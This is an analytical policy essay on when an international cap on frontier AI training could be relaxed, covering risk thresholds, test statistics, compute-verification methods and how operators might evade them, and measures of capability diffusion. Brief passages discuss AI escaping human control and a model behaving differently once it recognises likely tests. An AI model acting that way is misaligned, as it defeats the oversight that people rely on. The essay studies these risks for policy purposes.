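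The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At the NRC's benchmark rate, we would expect two. The three Fukushima reactors shared a cause, so counting them as one accident leaves three accidents in total. If the benchmark were accurate, the chance of three or more by now would be about one in three, so the record does not refute it. But calculations for individual plants often give 1 in 100,000 a year or less, and at that rate the chance would be only about 1 in 900. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design and many older plants were less safe than today's. Still, it suggests that the calculations omit some risks. The NRC's advisory committee warned in 1987 of "inevitable incompleteness in analysis".

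Frontier AI has almost no equivalent of the pump records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that researchers have only begun to adapt fault trees and similar methods, and that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control. The risk of misuse is easier to estimate. For nine kinds of cyber risk, some researchers have broken an attack into steps, estimated how much AI help makes each step easier, and combined the estimates. Criminals carry out cyberattacks all the time, which gives analysts a rate to start from.

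### A risk to one person and a risk to everyone

HSE's bands describe the risk to an individual, so they cannot be applied unchanged to a danger that everybody shares. Extinction would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, so a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which looks negligible for one person, amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. Over a century, it adds up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. At HSE's upper limit for the public, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, and the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1%.

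Regulators set stricter limits for large accidents. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, extends this limit by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Applied to 8 billion deaths, the rule would permit an extinction risk of 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for extinction risks, and no test could confirm that a risk is that low.

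Even this treats 8 billion deaths as only 8 billion times as bad as one. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents, though HSE notes that later research questioned such weighting. Industrial limits also leave out the later generations that extinction would prevent. HSE accepts that society may regard some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely. Anyone who takes that view of superintelligence would reject any maximum tolerable risk as a condition for lifting restrictions.

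### The number of tests a small risk requires

Tests can show directly that a risk is below a limit if the limit isn't too strict. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials if none fails, or about 4.7 million if one does.

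Aviation's limit would take 3 billion hours. That is over 340 years of testing for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that never landed.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that nobody could feasibly test life-critical software for long enough to establish such rates. Running several separately written versions would not solve the problem, because engineers would need equally long tests to show that the versions fail independently. The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that if an assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To be confident of a rate of 1 in a billion after the tests, the assessor must have had strong reasons to expect it before they began.

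Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so three million trials may be feasible. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million variations on one scenario may provide little more evidence than a single trial, and a model may behave differently in real use if it can identify likely tests.

The unit in which the limit is expressed also matters. A service that handled a billion conversations a day could meet a limit of one failure per million conversations and still fail a thousand times a day. That would be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were attempts to escape human control.

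### Proposed risk thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early proposal in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered this more principled than a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improved.

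Developers still do much the same, except that many skip the first step. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds remain the usual criterion and often omit context such as who might attack and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't assign a probability to any specific risk.

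According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model crosses a risk threshold. This is a good standard, but American and Chinese inspectors could not yet meet it if the threshold were a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe.

Many developers instead estimate marginal risk, which is how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed as the baseline shifts. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor can be 2.6 times as risky as the original even though every model passed. A treaty would need either a limit on total risk or a fixed baseline.

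*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) works toward an estimate of the chance that powerful AI escapes human control, which it calls the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper describes as apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test after colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, gave the figure as 3 in a million. Scientists had calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it released it, and that calculation matters more than the exact figure. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Engels and colleagues hope that experiments in which weaker models supervise stronger ones will eventually supply an estimate, but their experiments so far have used only simple games.

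They also point out that the danger recurs. If each new generation of superintelligence has a chance *p* of permanently escaping control, the chance that people are still in control after *k* generations is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This falls below half after 69 generations if *p* is 1%, and after seven if *p* is 10%. A treaty that limited only the risk of each generation would therefore not limit the total risk, since developers could release generations more often.

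If the parties did agree on a total, they would have to divide it as the Concorde officials did. Suppose they accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole world and expected ten developers with ten frontier models each. Each model's share would be 1 in 10 million a year. By the 3/*n* rule, the developers would need 30 million model-years without a failure to show that their models met this limit.

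### What experts estimate

Without a tested model of the danger, the Inspectorate would have to ask experts, and they disagree widely. According to Engels and colleagues, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the chance of losing control negligible, Dario Amodei puts it at roughly 10–20%, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

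Risk estimates also change with the wording of the question, so a treaty could hardly depend on them. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% when the question concerned AI advances in general, but 10% when it concerned people's inability to control AI. The second danger is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent.

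Somebody must then choose how to combine the estimates. Suppose that five experts put the risk at 50%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 1 in a million. Their average is 12% and their median is 1%. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.35%. If the treaty's limit were 0.5%, the cap would rise only under the geometric mean. But the geometric mean gives the most optimistic expert great influence. If that expert said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the result would fall to a quarter of its value. The average, by contrast, depends mostly on the most pessimistic expert.

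### Arguments for and against a number

A numerical limit can still help governments notice when they disagree. Without one, two governments may agree to an "acceptable" risk and find out only after signing that one meant 1 in 20 and the other 1 in a million.

Calculating a risk also makes people look for its causes. The first full study of American reactor risk, in 1975, drew attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which contributed to the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Critics attacked the study's probabilities, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident. The study's analysis of how accidents could unfold proved more useful than its overall risk estimates. In 1987, the NRC's advisers listed the limits of risk analysis but still expected regulators and industry to make more consistent decisions with safety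 goals than without them.

These benefits mostly require a model that other people can examine. Engineers who dispute a fault tree can argue about the failure rate of a particular pump. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, with no model behind either figure, neither can show where the other went wrong. A government that wants to keep the cap, or to raise it, can then choose the experts, the wording of the question or the method of averaging that gives the answer it wants.

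The event may also be hard to define. The NRC's 1986 policy proposed that the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material should be less than 1 in a million per reactor-year, but did not define "large". NRC staff tried for years to define it and gave up in 1993, even though radioactivity is easy to measure. "Loss of control" of an AI system would be harder to define.

For now, an estimated probability of catastrophe would be a poor trigger for raising the cap. Some estimates of misuse risk may become good enough sooner.

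### Using the number to set the required evidence

A risk limit can also be used more modestly, to decide how much evidence to ask for. In aviation, the FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, and that calculation alone generally cannot show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. It therefore also lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development, in which they document what each part must do and verify that the design confines faults. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this process has to be. Under HSE guidance for chemical sites, inspectors similarly expected deeper analysis the closer a site's estimated risk came to the intolerable limit. A rough estimate of the risk is enough to decide how much evidence to require.

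A treaty could apply the same idea to requests to raise the cap. The entries here are invented.

| Worst plausible failure | Tolerable chance per year | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that a company can repair | 1 in 100 | The developer's own tests |
| Thousands of deaths | 1 in 100,000 | Outside tests and a fault tree for each known route to harm |
| Permanent loss of control | Too small to demonstrate | A safety case begun before training, and inspectors with full access to the model |

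Inspectors would check whether the evidence existed and met a written standard, which is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A fixed list would also help prevent what HSE calls "paralysis by analysis", in which officials postpone a decision with the excuse that they need more information.

Much would depend on who judged the worst plausible failure. Boeing classed an unintended activation of flight-control software on the 737 MAX as "major", two levels below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. That classification allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI developers would have a similar incentive to describe their next model's worst failure as moderate, so the Inspectorate should choose the row itself before it sees the developer's evidence.

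Aviation's rules also draw on decades of crash investigations, from which engineers have learned which precautions prevent accidents. AI developers still lack that knowledge, so the evidence in the bottom row could reveal a badly run project, but even all of it together would not show that the risk was tolerable.

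## When is verification good enough to relax the limits?

A government would hesitate to raise the cap, even with good evidence that a slightly larger model was safe, if a rival might be secretly training an even larger one. One condition for relaxing the limits could therefore be that verification is good enough for inspectors to reliably catch anyone breaking the agreement.

Good verification could be enough to lift restrictions that exist only because inspectors can't tell permitted work from prohibited work. Raising the cap itself would also require evidence about the safety of the larger models, because a perfectly verified agreement can still permit a dangerous model.

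### Why looser limits can be harder to check

A rule that data centres stay switched off is the easiest to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. The blogger David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down (*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, 2026). On this view, better verification tools would let them reopen.

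A slightly looser rule would allow inference, which means running finished models, but ban large training runs. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart. If training runs were instead capped at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would also have to estimate the size of each run and check that several permitted runs are not stages of one prohibited run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls the cap arguably more technically demanding, but points out that it lets some training continue.

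*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses a facility's power use to identify training. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that a meter outside the operator's control can pick up. But the rhythm doesn't distinguish permitted training from prohibited training, and total energy use is only a weak guide to the amount of computation if the operator is trying to mislead.

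Raising the compute cap makes violations easier to find at hidden sites, but harder to recognise at declared ones. With 100 hidden chips, a cheater could complete a run just over MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. To exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, the cheater would need 100,000 chips and roughly 100 megawatts of power.

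### What nuclear inspectors measure

The IAEA has turned the vague aim of timely detection into numbers. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The "timeliness goal" is how soon inspectors should notice that this much is missing:

- one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium
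- three months for the same materials in spent fuel
- one year for natural or low-enriched uranium

These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Inspectors then plan their sampling around a chosen probability of detection, such as 90%, and usually keep the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from an IAEA framework in setting goals for AI verification, and judges each method partly on its effectiveness, its false alarm rate and how quickly states could set it up. A treaty could go further and define mature verification by three numbers: the probability of detecting a prohibited run, the false alarm rate, and the time to detection compared with breakout time, which is how long a party would need to complete a prohibited project after starting to cheat.

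The significant quantity for AI would be the smallest amount of effective compute that might produce a dangerous system. The parties might set the cap lower than this to be cautious. Nobody knows the right figure, and even the nuclear one is disputed. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the IAEA's quantities should be about one-eighth as large, because skilled designers need less material.

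### Breakout times and inspection intervals

For a training run, breakout time is the total computation divided by the combined speed of the hidden chips. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If real training achieves 40% of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10,000 chips would take about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and 100,000 chips would take about ten months.

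The interval between inspections has to be much shorter than the training run, because finding the site the day before the run ends would leave governments too little time to respond. If governments need 90 days to confirm a finding and respond, and each round of inspections has an even chance of finding the site, five independent rounds would have a 97% chance of finding it. All five would have to take place before the last 90 days of the run.

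| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Longest interval between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 18 months |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 40 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | None is short enough |

One inspection round every six and a half months would be enough for a site with 100,000 chips if each round were certain to find it. But repeated rounds are rarely independent, because inspectors who study the same kind of satellite image in five rounds may miss the same disguised building in all of them.

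Current detection methods leave this whole range in doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-class chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also estimate that around a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far cannot be traced to an owner. Gathering all of those in one secret project would be very hard, but anyone who did could finish the run before governments had time to respond.

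### Which tools are ready

| Component | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed, though researchers have traced most chips to their owners | Chips already missing |
| Data-centre inspection | Familiar from other industries, proposed for AI treaties | Needs access, and small sites are hard to find |
| On-chip mechanisms | Early research | The state being checked controls the chips |
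| Workload classification | Simulations and small prototypes | Poor at measuring the size of a run |
| Recomputation of sampled work | Pilot under construction | Tested only on a small scale |
| Audited compute disclosures | Proposed in November 2026 | Companies classify their own work |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has committed to them | No international role |
| Whistleblowers | Some national legal protection | Small projects employ few people |

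A registry would be much easier to keep for new chips than for old ones. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make the main processor in nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could record what leaves them. For existing chips, inspectors would depend on declarations and searches. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a classifier searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

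*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that giving inspectors physical access can often replace technical methods that don't work yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, claiming that inspectors who work alongside staff and question them could already make secret training runs extremely difficult. This is plausible for the buildings they can enter. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that even at a declared data centre, an operator could hide chips in secret rooms, so inspectors would need the right to look beyond the listed equipment.

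On-chip mechanisms would make chips report their own work, or stop running without a current licence. Scher considers this the ideal approach, but thinks current chips are not secure enough against a government that owns them and wants to tamper with them. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

Workload classification has produced the best results. In simulations of a data centre's power use, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid training in up to 73% of windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000. In a small experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same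 standard. A battery between the chips and the meter might hide the rhythm of power use more cheaply, although inspectors could move the meter.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on real measurements of the current that a chip draws. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor also needs a recording of permitted work as a baseline. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

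With recomputation, inspectors record the data that enter and leave a group of chips, then rerun a random sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they rerun 1 task in 1,000, an operator who falsifies 3,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of escaping notice. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building on a single rack of chips, whereas a frontier data centre has thousands of racks.

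### Disclosures, evaluators and whistleblowers

Audited disclosures would cover what a company does with its declared chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan for the AI Futures Project, would have each company log all its work, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. The company would classify the work by whether it made AI more capable, and might publish the totals every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The plan would then use the audited totals to limit the share that goes to capabilities.

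They concede that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, for instance by using outside computers or labelling capabilities research as something else. With further measures, they think the error could be held to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a million H100-class chips could misreport the work of 60,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 16 months. In a blog post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

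Embedded evaluators could catch some of what the logs don't record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. As a precedent, he cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

This kind of access would be much better than written questions. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent companies questionnaires for an earlier report, their lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could also redact what they had shared. In December, American AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor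 model safety'*). But China has little reason to trust auditors that American companies choose and pay, and would want its own inspectors or a joint team.

Whistleblowers might reveal a site that satellites can't recognise. California protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, but no treaty protects an engineer who reports a secret national project to foreign inspectors. Exposure is much more likely when more people are involved. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is 87% for a project with 200 people and 18% for one with 20.

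### Better algorithms and smaller projects

Breakout times shrink as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a project that would have taken 10,000 hidden chips eight years would take them less than eleven months. After about 13 months, 100,000 hidden chips would finish the same project in less than the 90 days allowed for a response.

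Verification that is good enough today may be inadequate next year. The parties to the treaty should regularly recalculate the significant quantity and shorten the inspection interval to match. At some point no interval will be short enough, and they will need faster responses, fewer untracked chips or slower algorithmic progress. Relaxing limits on research could bring that point closer, because a secret project could use any new algorithms that researchers published.

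Small research projects are even harder to detect. MIRI's draft would require monitoring only for groups of more than 16 H100-class chips. Sixteen chips can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is far too little for a frontier training run today but plenty for experiments with new algorithms. Scher calls verification of a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

Compute-based verification can still be useful because most discoveries would need large numbers of chips to produce a frontier system. But it offers little protection against a discovery that makes a dangerous system possible on a few hundred chips. A condition for lifting restrictions that is based on counting compute should not be presented as ruling out that possibility.

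### Trials with planted violations

A party that wants to keep the limits can always call verification immature. Governments did something similar in the whaling talks, where no text defined adequate inspection. A treaty could avoid that argument by specifying a trial in advance. The following clause is invented:

> Data centres may resume training below the cap once the Inspectorate passes a yearly trial. To pass, it must detect at least 45 of 46 planted violations within 40 days of the start of each, and raise no false alarms in 59 inspections of sites without violations.

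The 40 days come from the interval for 100,000 chips. If inspectors miss at most one of 46 violations, they have shown with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of violations like these. If they raise no false alarms in 59 inspections where there is no violation, they have shown with the same confidence that their false-alarm rate is below 5%. Inspectors who catch 99% of violations would pass the detection test about 92% of the time. Those who catch only 90% would still pass about one time in twenty by luck, which is a reason to limit repeat attempts.

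The people who run the trial must not be able to decide its result. A government that wanted the limits relaxed might plant obvious violations, and a rival that wanted delay might have its inspectors miss them on purpose. The parties could agree on a list of violations, each at least as large as the significant quantity, and let a separate team choose from it at random. Instruments could record alarms automatically, so that others would notice if an inspector ignored one.

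Planted violations can reveal flaws in a verification system that seems well designed. In 2015 undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to press reports. For AI verification, Amodo describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring tools and publishes the results, including failures. States could begin joint trials before they agree on a treaty, much as they have built most of the monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is still not in force.

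Hidden sites are much harder to include in an exercise, because nobody will build a secret facility with 100,000 chips for one. Organisers could instead leave some existing data centres off the inspectors' list and see whether the inspectors find them. But the owners of those buildings never tried to conceal them, so finding them would show little about whether inspectors could find sites that a state had hidden. Passing the exercise would therefore be a good reason to let declared data centres resume permitted work, but a weaker reason to believe that no secret ones exist.

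Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a nuclear precedent for joint trials. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Reagan administration held that nobody could verify it well enough. In the experiment, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Negotiators then added on-site measurements to the treaty, which took effect in December 1990. Better relations between the two governments helped, but negotiators also had measurements from both test sites to use.

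## Can the spread of frontier AI capability be measured for a treaty?

Inspectors can check only the states that have joined a treaty. If developers elsewhere catch up, or if anyone can download a model as strong as the cap allows, the parties will ask what the cap still achieves. They could therefore make the cap depend on capability diffusion, the spread of frontier-level AI to more states, companies and individuals. The closest precedents are export controls, which governments have often relaxed once buyers could get similar goods elsewhere.

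### Current readings

The spread of frontier AI capability could be measured by how far followers lag behind the frontier, how many followers there are, and how much computing capacity they have. Epoch AI, a research group, rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to measure computing capacity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and UK AISI run their own tests. Some of these measurements cover open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run because their developers publish the trained parameters.

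| Measure | Reading | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' lag behind American ones | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| The same lag on other tests | 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones | 4 months on average | From January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| The same lag on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | UK AISI |
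| Firms with a model at GPT-5's level or above | At least six, in two countries | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of Huawei's Horinger site relative to SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 7% | November 2026 | Epoch AI |

Finke's assumed lag of seven months is the Epoch average, and later estimates are both shorter and longer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched the overall performance of an American model from six months earlier. On hacking, it matched one from four months earlier. By late November the lag might be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

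Some reports give the US-China AI gap as a percentage, which would be misleading in a treaty. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March and said it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower. Stanford used scores from Arena, where users choose between two models' answers (Rogelberg, 2026). Those scores have no natural zero. If the leader has 1,500 points and the follower 1,460, the gap is 2.7%, but adding 1,000 points to every score would cut it to 1.6% without changing the models.

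The number of firms counted depends on the capability threshold. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of Chinese firms. At a threshold of 150 on Epoch's index, which was GPT-5's score, the qualifying firms included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from the United States and Alibaba and Moonshot from China. At 155, neither Alibaba nor Moonshot qualified. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 fell 0.06 points short of 150, with a confidence interval from about 148 to 157.

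### From test scores to months

An index combines many tests into one number. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. CAISI then looked for an older American model with a score like V4's and found GPT-5, released eight months before V4.

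The choice of tests can greatly change the measured lag. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An index of mathematics contests would show hardly any lag, because both models are close to full marks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 seemed only two months behind. The weighting of tests matters too. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, which is reasonable, but a government worried about cyberattacks could just as reasonably give hacking more weight.

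Even a single test can indicate either good progress or none, depending on whether partial success counts. In ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 earned 32% of the marks, which include credit for partial attacks, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable comparison models did so in an average of 20.

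Revisions to the index can also change a model's score. Between two editions, Epoch's score for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5, though the model was the same. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scores rose by about a point a month, so the revision raised DeepSeek's score by the equivalent of nearly two months of progress at that rate. The parties could specify one edition in the treaty, but that edition's tests would eventually become too easy. It would be safer to name a reference model and require that new tests preserve its score.

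Months are a particularly bad unit for measuring China's lag once a cap has stopped the leader. Epoch AI calculates the lag as the time since the best American model was no better than today's best Chinese one, treating scores within a point as equal. Suppose American models stop improving at a score of 160 and Chinese ones at 155, a level the Americans passed seven months earlier. After a year in which neither side improves, the measured lag has grown to nineteen months. If a Chinese model then reaches 159, the lag drops from nineteen months to zero. A treaty should therefore measure the distance to a fixed score.

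tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, raise a related problem. Chinese capability is partly homegrown and partly derived from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If American developers slowed down, the derived part would presumably slow too. The present lag therefore says little about how quickly China could catch up with a leader who had stopped.

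### Shares of computing capacity

Computing capacity is harder to fake than a test score, but also harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips. If that is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, the American site has the equivalent of almost 1.2 million. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under four weeks, and Horinger could do so in about a year. A cap on training runs at that size would therefore restrain both sites, despite the difference in their capacity.

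The share can also fall while the follower's capacity grows. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. It also reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months. If that continued, Horinger's share of the record would fall below 3%.

National shares of computing power would be more relevant than a comparison of two buildings, but they are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government doesn't have enough information to know how China uses computing power, and calls for a "Know Your Customer" scheme or similar. Epoch's tracker covers only an estimated 44% of the world total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers can rent a machine from abroad, so its location doesn't determine who uses it. The leading country can also change these shares through export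 policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Export controls and foreign availability

US export law has a formal test for controls that no longer work. Officials must find that the restricted country can get a comparable product from a non-American source, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as later amended, the president could keep a control despite such a finding if lifting it would harm national security, but then had to negotiate with other governments to cut off the foreign supply. If the negotiations failed, the control had to end after six months, or eighteen with an extension.

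Between 1995 and 2002, the US government repeatedly raised its thresholds for exporting powerful computers, which it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the level that required an individual licence went from 7,000 MTOPS in the policy announced in 1995 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. That is a 27-fold rise in a little over six years. The government raised the limit to keep up with the computer market, without requiring anyone to show that a 190,000-MTOPS machine was harmless.

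Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart supplied a method for the first of these increases in *Building on the Basics* (1995). They looked for two levels:

1. The lower level is the performance of the best computers that governments can no longer control. Computers become uncontrollable when they are numerous, small and cheap, when dealers resell them, and when owners can upgrade them without the manufacturer's help.
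2. The upper level is the least performance that important military uses require, leaving aside uses that uncontrollable machines can already serve.

A control is worth having only between the two levels. The study put the lower level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and projected that it would pass 7,000 within about two years. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later complained that the study had too little evidence that such machines were beyond control. It also found that officials had not properly assessed what rival states might do with them.

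For AI, the best open-weight model could set the lower level, and the weakest model that could cause a catastrophe would set the upper one. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. If the upper level were 170, a figure invented for illustration, and open-weight models gained a point a month, they would reach it in about a year and a half, leaving no room for a useful control. Nobody knows the actual upper level for AI, whereas the military users of the 1990s knew roughly what their calculations required.

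The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, set a threshold for export controls that would rise as open-weight models improved. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights and any closed model no stronger than the best open-weight one. The department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so the exemption was never tested in practice.

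### Why the same reading supports opposite policies

Those export controls were meant to keep a product from rivals, so it made sense to relax them once the rivals had it. A treaty on frontier AI would probably serve several purposes, and the wide spread of AI capability has different implications for each.

| Purpose of the limit | What wide diffusion implies |
|---|---|
| Keep a capability from a rival | The limit is futile at that level, so relax it |
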